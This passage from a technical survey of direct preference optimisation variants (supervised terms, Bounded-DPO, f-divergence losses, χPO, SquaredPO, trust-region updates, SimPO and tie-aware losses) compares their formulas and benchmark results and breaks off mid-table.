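4. Under some regularity conditions, the maximisation over policies and the minimisation over rewards can change places. Substituting DPO's expression for the reward then leaves the DPO loss plus a supervised loss on the baseline policy's answers, with weight α = ηβ.

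If the baseline policy is the distribution of preferred responses, this is the loss above. The paper proves that the learned policy's shortfall in true reward, compared with any policy the data cover well, shrinks in proportion to 1/√N for N pairs. The exchange in step 4 requires a property close to convexity. Linear reward models have this property, but large neural networks are not guaranteed to.

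### How strong the supervised term really is

Cho and colleagues write the total push on the preferred response's log-probability as βσ(−d) + α. Dividing by the push against the rejected response, βσ(−d), gives a ratio of

1 + α/(βσ(−d)).

This has the same role as DPO-Positive's 1 + λ, but it applies even when the preferred response is already more likely than under the reference model. It also grows as training succeeds, because σ(−d) shrinks while α stays fixed. On pairs that the policy already orders correctly by a wide margin, the DPO gradient is nearly zero, while the supervised term still contributes to the update.

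Cho and colleagues object that at the common settings β = 0.1 and α = 1, the supervised part outweighs the DPO part by a factor of at least ten, and by their formula the factor is 20 at the start of training. These ratios hold if the supervised loss sums the log-probabilities of all the tokens. If it averages them, as in the experiment on mathematical reasoning below, α = 1 has the same effect on a 200-token answer as α = 1/200 with a summed loss. The supervised part is then a tenth of the DPO part at the start, and the two become equal only when the margin reaches about 2.9. For answers of this length, two papers that both report α = 1 can therefore use supervised terms that differ in strength by a factor of 200.

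*Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* used η = 0.005. Since α = ηβ, the ratio is 1 + η/σ(−d) for a summed loss, or 1.01 at the start of training. The reported gains are correspondingly modest. When GPT-4 compared answers to 150 held-out prompts, the regularised model won 56 per cent of comparisons against DPO in the Mistral-7B series and 54 per cent in the Gemma-7B series. The standard error is about four points, so neither result is clearly better than chance. On AlpacaEval 2, the regularised model's length-controlled win rate was 23.3 per cent against DPO's 21.2 in the Mistral series, and 15.5 against 15.4 in the Gemma series. The preferred responses stayed noticeably more likely than under DPO, though.

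The supervised term does not keep any response's probability near its reference value. It pushes the preferred response's probability towards one and leaves the rejected response's probability as unconstrained as in DPO. Responses outside the pair can gain less probability because the preferred response takes up more of it. The weight α needs tuning, and its effect depends on response length unless the loss averages over tokens.

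### A large gain in mathematical reasoning

Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024) got the best result for the supervised term in *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*. They started with Llama-2-70B-chat and the roughly 7,500 training problems of GSM8K. The model generated 30 solutions to each problem, and each training pair matched a solution that reached the correct answer with one that didn't. They trained on 55,000 to 60,000 such pairs with the combined loss, averaging the supervised part over tokens, then repeated the procedure with the new model. They tried four values of α and chose 1, with β = 0.1.

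| Training, starting from Llama-2-70B-chat | GSM8K accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 55.6 |
| DPO | 61.8 |
| Supervised fine-tuning on the preferred solutions, then DPO | 60.3 |
| Supervised fine-tuning on the preferred solutions | 65.2 |
| DPO plus supervised term, one round | 73.1 |
| DPO plus supervised term, four rounds | 81.6 |

The one-round comparison with DPO uses the same pairs, so the difference of 11 points comes from the loss. Fine-tuning on the correct solutions beforehand did not have the same effect. Pang, Yuan and colleagues also tracked log-probabilities during training. With DPO alone, the correct solutions became less likely, especially when the model had already learned to imitate them. Supervised fine-tuning alone made the correct and the incorrect solutions more likely by similar amounts. Only the combined loss made the correct solutions more likely and the incorrect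 ones less likely.

The fall in the correct solutions' probability explains the gain more directly than the account in other work. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* suggests that DPO teaches the model to tell good reasoning from bad but not to produce it, since a preferred response may be very different from anything the model would write. That doesn't fit this experiment well, because the model wrote nearly all of the preferred solutions itself, and human-written ones were used only where every sample was wrong.

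Each round uses the previous round's model as the reference, so after four rounds the policy has no direct tie to the original model. The later rounds brought smaller gains of 4.9, 3.1 and then 0.5 points.

It is less certain that the effect carries over to other settings. Cho and colleagues saw a slight drop in GSM8K accuracy with a supervised term, but their model was much smaller and was trained on an existing dataset instead of its own solutions. Either difference could explain the drop.

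### Using the supervised loss on some pairs only

Pang, Zhu and colleagues replace DPO with the supervised loss on the pairs where they expect DPO to do harm. Their method, MixDPO, sorts the pairs in UltraFeedback by the gap between the two responses' scores. It runs DPO on the pairs with a gap of at least 0.5, starting with the largest, and then supervised fine-tuning on the preferred responses of the remaining 7,387 pairs. On a fine-tuned Llama-3-8B, the length-controlled win rate was 14.4 per cent with MixDPO, compared with 9.4 per cent with DPO.

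The gain depends heavily on which pairs get the supervised loss. To simulate errors in the scores, Pang, Zhu and colleagues replaced the tenth of the data that had the smallest score gaps with the tenth just above it. The win rate dropped to 8.7 per cent, below plain DPO. It was 7.1 per cent when a reward model's scores determined which pairs counted as close. Supervised training on all of the preferred responses, without DPO, gave a win rate of 0.3 per cent, so imitating this dataset is not useful by itself and seems to help only in small amounts after DPO.

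### Limiting the pull of the rejected response

Cho and colleagues' own method, Bounded-DPO, leaves the preferred response's part of the loss unchanged and limits what the policy can gain by suppressing the rejected one. In place of π_θ(y_l|x), the loss uses a mixture of the policy and the reference model, μπ_θ(y_l|x) + (1 − μ)π_ref(y_l|x), with μ between 0 and 1. (The paper calls this weight λ, but it has nothing to do with DPO-Positive's λ.) In terms of log-ratios, the loss becomes

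L = −log σ(β[h(y_w) − log(μe^(h(y_l)) + 1 − μ)]).

Suppose that μ = 0.5. Even if the rejected response's probability falls to zero, the logarithm falls only to log 0.5, or −0.69. At β = 0.1 this widens the margin by at most 0.07, and any further improvement has to come from the preferred response. The push against the rejected response's log-probability also weakens as that probability falls. It is 50 per cent as strong as the push on the preferred response at the start of training and 5 per cent as strong once h(y_l) has reached −3, whereas under DPO the two are always equally strong.

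The bound also limits how much probability the preferred response can lose. If the loss on a pair never rises above its starting value, the preferred response keeps at least a fraction 1 − μ of its reference probability, so at μ = 0.5 it can lose no more than half. Cho and colleagues prove this for a dataset with a single pair. In ordinary training, the average loss can fall while the loss on one pair rises, and the effects of training on other examples could still push a preferred response's probability below this limit.

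For that single pair, the loss is minimised only when the policy gives the preferred response a probability of one. So Bounded-DPO, like the supervised term, has no upper limit that keeps the policy near the reference model. The loss does little to push the rejected response's probability far down. The method adds one setting to tune, μ, and reduces to DPO at μ = 1. Cho and colleagues found it better than DPO at every value of μ they tried, with 0.5 the best overall.

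The table applies each loss to the running example, with β = 0.1 and 200-token answers. The supervised rows leave out a constant that depends only on the reference model.

| Loss | No change (0, 0) | Log-ratios +2 and −3 | Log-ratios −4 and −9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.69 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| DPO-Positive, λ = 5 | 0.69 | 0.47 | 1.70 |
| DPO + supervised term, α = 1, averaged over tokens | 0.69 | 0.46 | 0.49 |
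| DPO + supervised term, α = 1, summed over tokens | 0.69 | −1.53 | 4.47 |
| Bounded-DPO, μ = 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.57 | 0.87 |

All four modifications give a lower loss to the case in which the preferred response has become more likely, but with the averaged supervised term the loss differs only slightly between the two cases. With that term, the loss is still clearly lower when the preferred response has fallen to less than 2 per cent of its original probability than when nothing has changed.

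### Tests on the same data

Cho and colleagues compared the four losses on two sizes of Qwen2.5, using GSM8K and IFEval, a set of 541 prompts with instructions that a program can check. Pang, Zhu and colleagues tested three of the losses on Llama-3-8B. All scores are percentages.

| Test | DPO | DPO-Positive | DPO + supervised term | Bounded-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval, Qwen2.5-0.5B | 25.3 | 26.5 | 26.0 | 27.2 |
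| IFEval, Qwen2.5-7B | 72.7 | 72.5 | 73.5 | 74.3 |
| GSM8K, Qwen2.5-0.5B | 27.5 | 29.0 | 26.9 | 30.0 |
| AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled, Llama-3-8B | 9.4 | 4.5 | 4.3 | – |

The differences in the first three rows are small, and each score comes from one run, using the learning rate and number of passes that worked best for that method. Bounded-DPO scores highest every time, but its inventors ran the tests. DPO-Positive's lead over DPO on the small model disappears on the larger one.

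In the last row, both remedies do much worse than plain DPO. DPO-Positive's raw win rate was 4.0 per cent, below the 10.2 per cent of the model before any preference training. This is a reason for caution, but the comparison is probably not a fair measure of either method. The team behind SimPO, a method without a reference model, had already tuned and released the DPO model. Pang, Zhu and colleagues trained the two alternatives themselves, and their account of the comparison gives no values for λ or α. Those settings matter a lot, so poor tuning could explain much of the gap.

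Cho and colleagues' deliberately extreme 100-pass runs, one for each loss, show more clearly how far the policy can drift. At 50 to 100 times the learning rate of their main experiments, the KL divergence from the reference model reached 372 with DPO, 347 with the supervised term, 240 with DPO-Positive and 177 with Bounded-DPO. Asked to solve X² + 3 = 12, the DPO model repeated the equation endlessly, and the model with the supervised term produced a long string of meaningless fractions. The DPO-Positive model wrote a fluent solution with the wrong answer, 0.8. The Bounded-DPO model reached the correct answers, 3 and −3, but made a mistake on the way. One prompt is weak evidence, but the KL figures are consistent with the formulas, in which the supervised term keeps the preferred responses likely but does almost nothing else to keep the policy near its starting point.

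### Penalising the reference model's own answer

The methods so far use only the two answers in the pair. Sun's DPO with Penalization adds a third, the greedy answer y_g, which the reference model generates by picking the most likely token at every step. The reference model generates these answers once, before training, and the loss pushes the policy away from them.

The squeezing effect gives some reason to penalise the reference model's greedy answer, since the response that gains probability is the trained model's own most likely one, which may be no better than the rejected response. The penalty acts where much of the lost probability is likely to go. However, it doesn't stop the preferred response from losing probability, and it partly reverses the reference model's usual role. The DPO part of the loss still measures both labelled answers against the reference model, while the added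 term penalises that model's greedy answer.

The penalty has a gate. Let r = log π_θ(y_w|x) − log π_θ(y_l|x), the difference between the policy's own log-probabilities, without the reference model. The penalty acts only if r is negative, meaning that the policy still finds the rejected response more likely than the preferred one. The full loss is

L = L_DPO + λ_pen · w · L_pen,

where w = max(−r, 0) in the best-performing version. If the preferred response has a log-probability of −120 and the rejected one −110, then w = 10. If the order is right, w = 0. Training treats w as a fixed number, so no gradient passes through it.

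Because r compares whole responses, it depends on their length. Suppose the preferred response has 300 tokens with an average log-probability of −0.5 per token, and the rejected one has 200 tokens with an average of −0.6. The preferred response is more likely per token, but the totals are −150 and −120, so the penalty applies with w = 30. Pairs with a long preferred response will incur the penalty more often than others.

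Sun tried three forms of L_pen on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and searched for the best settings of each. Two come from machine unlearning, the study of how to make a model forget something. In the formulas, p_t is the policy's probability for token t of the greedy answer, ā is the average of log p_t, and β_p and γ_p are the penalty's settings.

| Penalty | L_pen | Best λ_pen | Length-controlled win rate (%) |
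|---|---|---|---|
| None (DPO) | – | – | 41.84 |
| Unlikelihood | −average of log(1 − p_t) | 0.01 | 41.36 |
| NPO | −(2/β_p) log σ(−β_p h(y_g)) | 0.01 | 43.94 |
| SimNPO | −(2/β_p) log σ(−β_p ā − γ_p) | 1.0 | 46.35 |

The hundredfold difference in λ_pen between NPO and SimNPO is again mostly due to answer length. NPO uses the log-ratio of the whole answer, while SimNPO uses an average over tokens, so for a 200-token answer the same weight produces a push of roughly 1 in NPO and 0.007 in SimNPO. With w = 10, SimNPO's push against the greedy answer is about 0.07, slightly more than the initial push of 0.05 that DPO applies to each labelled answer at β = 0.1. With w = 30, SimNPO's push is four times as large as DPO's, so the penalty can dominate the update on badly ordered pairs.

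Replacing the linear weight with a constant, a square root or a square lowered the win rate to between 44.2 and 45.2. These drops are fairly small, which suggests that the form of the penalty matters more than the form of the weight.

The main results, all on AlpacaEval 2, include the strongest of Sun's other baselines for each model. For Gemma, that baseline was AlphaDPO, which adapts the required margin to each pair.

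| Model | Method | Raw win rate (%) | Length-controlled win rate (%) | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | DPO | 39.49 | 41.84 | 1,909 |
| | SimPO | 37.65 | 44.01 | 1,763 |
| | DPO with Penalization | 47.57 | 46.35 | 2,057 |
| Gemma-2-9B | DPO | 70.40 | 66.90 | 1,900 |
| | AlphaDPO | 65.32 | 74.90 | 1,682 |
| | DPO with Penalization | 73.76 | 78.22 | 1,970 |

The model trained with the penalty gave longer answers than DPO's, by 8 per cent on Llama and 4 per cent on Gemma. On Llama, correcting for length cuts its lead over DPO from 8.1 points to 4.5. On Gemma, the judge preferred its answers only slightly more often than DPO's, a raw lead of 3.4 points. The correction raises that lead to 11.3 points, so most of it comes from the statistical adjustment.

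Sun ranked the settings by AlpacaEval 2 score and reported the best of them on the same benchmark, which makes the headline figures somewhat optimistic. The five best settings on Llama all scored at least 43.5, so the gain over DPO doesn't depend on one setting, but the fifth scored below SimPO.

AlpacaEval 2 is also the only benchmark in the paper, and it mostly measures how helpful a general answer seems to a judge model. Sun calls for tests of reasoning, factuality and safety, and for a way to tell harmful greedy answers from acceptable ones. The reference model's greedy answer to a simple factual question is often correct, but the penalty still pushes against it whenever the gate is open.

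## Changing the distance measure or the reference model

Some methods change the derivation of the DPO loss, whereas DPO-Positive and the supervised term only add to the loss. The log-ratio appears in the DPO loss only because RLHF measures the distance between the policy and the reference model with the KL divergence, so a different distance gives a different loss. Methods can also update the reference model during training or do without one.

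### Replacing the KL divergence

Write u = π_θ(y|x)/π_ref(y|x), so that h(y) = log u. An f-divergence averages some function f of this ratio over the reference model's answers:

D_f(π_θ ‖ π_ref) = Σ_y π_ref(y|x) f(u),

where f(1) = 0. The usual definition also requires f to be convex, which guarantees that the divergence is never negative. Choosing f(u) = u log u gives the KL divergence.

Now let the policy maximise the expected reward minus β D_f. At the best policy, moving a little probability from one answer to another cannot help, so r(x, y) − β f′(u) has the same value for every answer. The reward is therefore β f′(u) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels in the Bradley–Terry model, as β log Z(x) did, and the loss for one pair is

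L = −log σ(β[f′(u_w) − f′(u_l)]).

For the KL divergence f′(u) = log u + 1. The ones cancel, which leaves DPO.

Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Reverse KL*, derived this family of losses and called it f-DPO. The derivation fails if the best policy gives some answer a probability of exactly zero, because no probability can then move away from that answer, so they require f′ to be undefined at zero. Both directions of the KL divergence meet this requirement, as does the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a compromise between the two, but the chi-squared divergence does not.

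Their experiments on Anthropic's dialogues, with a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, show a trade-off between accuracy and variety. The usual KL divergence gave the highest accuracy, 67.2 per cent, and the least varied answers. Jensen–Shannon divergence reached 66.8 per cent. The forward KL divergence swaps the two models in the formula, so it penalises a policy for no longer producing answers that the reference model gives. It led to the most varied answers but an accuracy of only 54.3 per cent.

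### Chi-squared preference optimization

In over-optimisation, a policy keeps improving by its own implicit reward while its answers get worse. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found it in DPO and two related methods at three model sizes, from 1 to 6.9 billion parameters. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, blame the KL divergence for being too weak. They use the chi-squared divergence, with f(u) = ½(u − 1)², and add the KL divergence so that the loss still follows. The derivative of the sum is u + log u, which gives the χPO loss:

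L = −log σ(β[u_w + log u_w − u_l − log u_l]).

They also clip the margin to a fixed range.

The extra u limits how much probability an answer can gain. If rewards lie between 0 and R, the best policy under the KL divergence can make an answer up to e^(R/β) times as likely as the reference model does. The limit under χPO is 1 + R/β. These limits are about 22,000 and 11 when R = 1 and β = 0.1.

An example from the paper, with numbers added here, shows why this matters. Answer A has a reward of 0.5 and D a reward of 0, and training learns both correctly. One of B and C has a reward of 1 and the other 0, but the preference data contain neither, so training may assign the reward of 1 to the wrong one. The table shows the best policies for β = 0.1 when B has the reward of 1 but training assigns it to C.

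| | A | B | C | D | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| DPO | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.94 | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| χPO | 0.72 | 0.00 | 0.26 | 0.02 | 0.36 |

DPO cuts A's probability to an eighth, even though A is the preferred response in any pair with D. This likelihood displacement comes from an incorrect estimate about a response outside the data. Huang and colleagues prove that adding a supervised term to DPO does not solve the problem.

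The paper also proves a bound on χPO's shortfall in reward against any chosen policy. The bound depends on how well the reference model covers that policy's answers, whereas DPO's depends on the worst-covered policy it could have learned. The proof assumes that the model can represent the best policy and that implicit rewards are bounded. The best β also depends on quantities that nobody knows in advance.

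In their experiments, a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model learned to summarise Reddit posts. The table gives win rates against a baseline, averaged over three runs.

| β | Passes over the data | DPO (%) | χPO (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 55.8 | 56.5 |
| 0.05 | 2 | 50.3 | 56.1 |
| 0.05 | 4 | 38.0 | 48.0 |
| 0.005 | 1 | 14.7 | 50.6 |
| 0.005 | 4 | 0.5 | 51.6 |

χPO and DPO perform equally well after one pass over the training data at β = 0.05, a standard setting for DPO. χPO's advantage is that it still works at settings where DPO fails. This is useful when nobody has tuned β, but χPO's best performance is no higher than DPO's.

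### Nonconvex divergences

*Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, by Pipano, Sabach and colleagues, shows that f need not be convex. Provided f′(u) has a limit as u approaches zero, the f-DPO loss can be derived if and only if that limit is −∞. In that case, raising an answer's probability above zero always improves the objective, so the best policy gives every answer some probability.

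A second condition concerns displacement. Pipano and colleagues prove that the f-DPO loss also solves a different problem, in which the divergence term covers only the labelled answers. Suppose that f has its minimum at u = c, with c no greater than 1, and that some unlabelled answer has at least as high a reward as any labelled one. The solution to that problem then gives every labelled answer at most c times its reference probability. The minimum is at 0.37 for DPO's u log u and at 0.57 for χPO's function. Pipano and colleagues therefore call f displacement-resistant if its minimum is at 1 or above, which they present as a necessary but not sufficient condition.

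Their own choice is f(u) = ½(log u)², which has its minimum at 1. Its derivative is (log u)/u, so the loss, called SquaredPO, is

L = −log σ(β[h(y_w)/u_w − h(y_l)/u_l]).

This looks like DPO with β/u in place of β. When an answer loses probability, its own β grows.

However, the displacement condition can't be used to identify which losses resist displacement, because its result depends on how one writes f. Adding a multiple of u − 1 to f leaves the divergence unchanged, because both models' probabilities sum to one. It also leaves the loss unchanged, because f′ shifts by a constant that cancels. For example, u log u − u + 1 gives exactly the DPO loss but has its minimum at 1, so DPO passes the test. Similarly, ½(log u)² + u − 1 gives the SquaredPO loss but has its minimum at 0.57, so SquaredPO fails.

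The shape of f′ is more informative. The table shows how far one answer's log-ratio must move, with the other answer unchanged, before each loss predicts a 90 per cent probability of a win at β = 0.1. The table leaves out χPO's clipping.

| Loss | f′(u), up to a constant | Preferred response rises to | Or rejected response falls to |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | log u | +22 | −22 |
| f-DPO, Jensen–Shannon | log(u/(1 + u)) | Not possible | −23 |
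| f-DPO, forward KL | −1/u | Not possible | −3.1 |
| χPO | u + log u | +3.0 | −21 |
| SquaredPO | (log u)/u | Not possible | −2.3 |

χPO makes it easy to satisfy the loss by raising the preferred response. SquaredPO is nearly satisfied once the rejected response has fallen to a tenth of its reference probability, and from then on the pair has little influence. It even pushes the preferred response back down if that response becomes more than 2.7 times as likely as under the reference model.

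This fits the experiments, in which Pipano and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on Reddit summaries with β = 0.01. They measured win rates against the model before training.

| Passes over the data | DPO (%) | χPO (%) | SquaredPO (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.8 | 51.2 | 50.8 |
| 2 | 45.0 | 48.9 | 50.6 |
| 4 | 34.7 | 48.3 | 51.0 |

SquaredPO avoids the damage that DPO does over several passes. But a model that had learned nothing would score 50, so a steady 51 is weak evidence of learning. After one pass, the three methods also had almost equal length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, between 29.2 and 29.6 per cent.

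The effect on displacement is clearer. Under DPO, 99.6 per cent of the preferred responses that became less likely in the first pass kept losing probability in every later pass, compared with 4.2 per cent under SquaredPO. For a small Qwen2 model on UltraFeedback, the figures were 35.6 and 1.6 per cent. Preferred responses still lost probability under SquaredPO, but less than under DPO. The experiments used standard DPO settings rather than ones tuned for SquaredPO, so its best performance may be higher.

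The same table gives χPO some independent support, but Çağatan and Akgün (2025) mention without giving details, in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, that they could not reproduce χPO's results.

### Updating the reference model during training

As a pair's margin grows, its weight σ(−d) shrinks and the loss flattens. Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2024), in *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment*, suspect that this traps training: once preferred responses have started to lose probability, the loss is too flat to reverse the fall. Their method, trust-region DPO (TR-DPO), lets the reference model follow the policy in one of two ways:

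- A soft update follows every training step. Each weight of the reference model becomes α times the policy's weight plus 1 − α times its own old value.
- A hard update copies the policy into the reference model every τ steps.

The pair with log-ratios of +2 and −3 has a weight of 0.38 at β = 0.1. A hard update resets both log-ratios to zero and the weight to 0.5. The policy can then widen the gap by another 5, and this can repeat after each update, so β no longer limits the total distance from the original model. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* gives a different reason for the method, that a KL penalty would otherwise grow until it dominates the loss, but the DPO loss contains no such penalty.

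With soft updates at α = 0.6, the reference model trails the policy by less than one step on average, so every margin stays near zero and every weight near 0.5. This is close to the unweighted training that made Rafailov and colleagues' model repeat "when" over and over. A small learning rate and a short run presumably prevent the same outcome here.

The gains on Llama-3-8B were large when training started from a base model fine-tuned on chat data, and smaller when it started from the finished Instruct model. The AlpacaEval 2 scores are length-controlled win rates.

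| Starting model | Benchmark | DPO (%) | Soft updates, α = 0.8 (%) | Hard updates, τ = 32 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | AlpacaEval 2 | 18.2 | 27.3 | 27.7 |
| Base | Arena-Hard | 15.9 | 21.3 | 20.2 |
| Instruct | AlpacaEval 2 | 40.3 | 43.5 | 42.8 |
| Instruct | Arena-Hard | 32.6 | 34.7 | 32.4 |

Gorbatovski and colleagues followed the SimPO paper's set-up and copied its DPO scores, so small differences in score mean little. Their direct comparisons on Pythia models were less one-sided. TR-DPO won more often than it lost in eight of twelve tests on dialogue and summaries, but on summaries with the 12-billion-parameter model, it lost slightly to DPO with both kinds of update.

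Updating the reference model during training also uses more memory, because a program can no longer compute the reference probabilities once and discard the model. *A Comprehensive Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) describes sDPO, a variant that divides the data into parts and updates the reference model as it works through them.

### Training without a reference model

SimPO (Simple Preference Optimization) drops the reference model. Its implicit reward is β times the average log-probability per token. With |y| for the number of tokens in an answer, the loss is

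L = −log σ((β/|y_w|) log π_θ(y_w|x) − (β/|y_l|) log π_θ(y_l|x) − γ).

Dividing by length matters because a total log-probability falls with every added token. In the earlier example, the preferred response has 300 tokens and a total of −150, while the rejected one has 200 tokens and a total of −120. SimPO compares the averages, −0.5 and −0.6, and so treats the pair as correctly ordered. The average is also closer to what determines a model's output, because the model generates text one token at a time.

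The constant γ is the target margin. With β = 2 and γ = 0.5, this pair scores 2 × 0.1 − 0.5 = −0.3, and the loss is 0.85. The pair still has a large effect on training because the preferred response leads by less than the target. The loss keeps falling as the lead grows past γ, so training can continue to widen it.

DPO has a target margin of its own. Its margin equals

β[log π_θ(y_w|x) − log π_θ(y_l|x)] − β[log π_ref(y_w|x) − log π_ref(y_l|x)],

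and the second bracket is a fixed number for each pair. SimPO replaces it with the same γ for all pairs. Çağatan and Akgün tracked the average of that bracket over each batch while training a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model and found that it stayed within a fairly narrow range. They suggest that a reference model in offline training may mainly supply a bounded margin. Batch averages can hide large differences between pairs, however.

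They also derive the core of SimPO from maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, which rewards a policy for spreading its probability widely. Replacing the KL term with an entropy bonus of strength α makes the best policy proportional to exp(r/α), and the reward becomes α log π(y|x) plus a term that cancels. The result is DPO with a reference model that assigns every answer the same probability. SimPO adds the division by length and the target margin for practical reasons, as the derivation produces neither.

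### Over-optimisation and drift without a reference model

SimPO trains on a fixed set of pairs. Çağatan and Akgün tested whether its underlying objective also works online, where the policy generates new answers and a reward model scores them. They trained Pythia models of three sizes to summarise Reddit posts, with six strengths of entropy bonus, and compared the results with ordinary KL-constrained RLHF.

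| Model size | Entropy bonus, learning rate 10⁻⁶ | Entropy bonus, lower learning rates |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | Over-optimised | Stable, but equally good with no bonus |
| 2.8 billion | Over-optimised | Over-optimised; no better than before training |
| 6.9 billion | Over-optimised | Stable |

RLHF with a KL term remained stable at 10⁻⁶. Without the KL term, the policy moved further at each successive update, even in runs that looked healthy at first, and much tighter limits on the update size did not prevent this in the 2.8-billion-parameter model. Çağatan and Akgün attribute this to the missing KL term, which pulls a drifting policy back by lowering its reward. An entropy bonus raises the reward of any answer that becomes less likely, so it can add to the drift.

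To test this, they reversed the sign of the bonus. The smallest model then trained well at 10⁻⁶, but there was still no stable setting for the 2.8-billion-parameter model. Entropy is therefore at most part of the cause. They ran each configuration only once, so the odd result that the middle-sized model was the least stable could be due to chance.

Over-optimisation also occurs in offline training. With a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, SimPO over-optimised the 1-billion-parameter model at every margin γ tested, and larger margins made the problem worse. SimPO worked well at a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁷. Without a reference model, limiting how far the policy moves depends largely on the learning rate.

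### When a weak reference model holds learning back

Distance from the reference model is a poor guide to quality by itself. In the maximum-entropy runs, the 2.8-billion-parameter model collapsed but the 1- and 6.9-billion-parameter models did not, even though their KL divergences were similar. Gorbatovski and colleagues had GPT-4 rate a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model's answers to 150 provocative prompts. DPO and TR-DPO did equally well close to the starting model. Further away, DPO's answers got worse, while TR-DPO's kept improving and reached a higher peak.

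*Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation* (2025) argues that when the reference model ranks a pair wrongly, the gradient shrinks and the order becomes harder to reverse. In the example of the 300- and 200-token answers, the reference model's log-probabilities are −150 for the preferred response and −120 for the rejected one, a gap of 30 in the wrong direction. Training starts at the normal weight of 0.5. At β = 0.1, once the policy has narrowed the gap to 8, DPO predicts a win for the preferred response with 90 per cent probability. The pair's weight has then fallen to 0.1, although the rejected response is still about 3,000 times as likely under the policy. Halving β would let the policy reverse the order before the weight fell that low, and a hard update would restore the weight to 0.5. SimPO averages log-probabilities over tokens, which puts this pair in the right order from the start.

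A reference model can also be weak because it rarely writes good answers. A tight limit on moving away from it then protects against errors but also blocks improvement. If training had happened to favor B, the correct choice, in Huang and colleagues' example, DPO would give B a probability of 0.94, for an average reward of 0.97. χPO would give it only 0.26, for an average reward of 0.62. Staying close to the reference model raises the average reward when the learned reward is wrong about rare answers, and lowers it by about as much when the learned reward is right.

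## Learning from ties as well as wins and losses

DPO needs a winner in every pair, so developers must discard ties or pick a winner anyway. In *TODO*, Guo, Yin and colleagues (2024) found identical scores in 17.0 per cent of UltraFeedback's 383,000 pairs. In conversations from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare two chatbots' answers, 29.4 per cent of votes were ties. In one UltraFeedback pair, both answers describe Ninette de Valois as a dancer, choreographer and founder of the Royal Ballet. GPT-4 gave each a score of 8.5, but a widely used version of the dataset lists one of them as preferred.

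Large developers usually discard tied pairs. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024) cites the Llama 3 report, which describes dropping pairs of similar responses, and the Qwen2 report, which describes pairing only the best and worst of several answers. But ties also carry information that training can use. Training on a tie discourages the policy from favouring either answer more than the reference model does. This keeps the policy near the reference model on that pair, whereas β applies to every pair.

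### The Rao–Kupper model

To learn from ties, a method needs a rule that gives them a probability. Rao and Kupper proposed one in 1967, based on a judge who can't perceive small differences. The judge perceives the true reward difference d plus a random error with a logistic distribution. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the judge chooses answer 1 whenever the perceived difference is positive, which happens with probability σ(d). Under the Rao–Kupper model, the judge chooses answer 1 only if the perceived difference is above a threshold α, chooses answer 2 only if it is below −α, and otherwise declares a tie. The probabilities are

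P(1 wins) = σ(d − α),

P(2 wins) = σ(−d − α),

P(tie) = (e^(2α) − 1) σ(d − α) σ(−d − α).

When α = 0, ties have zero probability and the model reduces to Bradley–Terry. Two equally good answers tie with probability (e^α − 1)/(e^α + 1).

TODO (Tie-rank Oriented Direct Preference Optimization), by Guo and colleagues, and DPO-RK, by Chen and colleagues, both replace d with the DPO margin. They are the same method with different values of the threshold α. TODO's main setting, α = 0.5, gives equal answers a 24 per cent chance of a tie, while DPO-RK's α = ln 3 (about 1.10) gives them a 50 per cent chance.

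### The Davidson model

In the Bradley–Terry model, the odds of a win against a loss are e^d, or 1.65 at a margin of 0.5. The Rao–Kupper threshold changes these odds, to 2.11 for α = ln 3. Davidson proposed a model in 1970 that keeps them at e^d and makes the probability of a tie proportional to the geometric mean of the two win probabilities:

P(1 wins) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d) + 2νe^(−d/2)),

P(tie) = 2νe^(−d/2) × P(1 wins).

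The parameter ν controls how often answers tie, and equal answers tie with probability ν/(1 + ν). Chen and colleagues' second method, DPO-D, uses this model with ν = 1, so equal answers again tie half the time. The table gives the probabilities of a win, a tie and a loss for answer 1.

| Margin d | Rao–Kupper, α = 0.5 | Rao–Kupper, α = ln 3 | Davidson, ν = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.38 / 0.24 / 0.38 | 0.25 / 0.50 / 0.25 | 0.25 / 0.50 / 0.25 |
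| 0.5 | 0.50 / 0.23 / 0.27 | 0.35 / 0.48 / 0.17 | 0.32 / 0.49 / 0.19 |
| 3 | 0.92 / 0.05 / 0.03 | 0.87 / 0.11 / 0.02 | 0.67 / 0.30 / 0.03 |

For small margins, the choice of threshold matters much more than the choice between the two models. At larger margins, ties remain much more likely under the Davidson model than under the other. A tie can be the most likely outcome only if the threshold α is above ln 2 (about 0.69), so at α = 0.5 it never is, even for two equal answers.

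### Losses and gradients

The loss for each pair is minus the logarithm of the probability of the judge's verdict. For the Rao–Kupper model this gives

L_win = −log σ(d − α),

L_tie = −log σ(d − α) − log σ(−d − α) − log(e^(2α) − 1),

and for the Davidson model

L_win = log(1 + e^(−d) + 2νe^(−d/2)),

L_tie = L_win + d/2 − log 2ν.

All four gradients have the same form as DPO's, −βw[∇ log π_θ(y_1|x) − ∇ log π_θ(y_2|x)], where y_1 is the winner or, for a tie, either of the two answers. Only the weight w differs. (Both papers omit the factor β from some of their gradients, which changes the size of the step but not its direction.)

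| Loss | w for a win | w for a tie | Win, d = 0.5 | Tie, d = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | σ(−d) | – | 0.38 | – |
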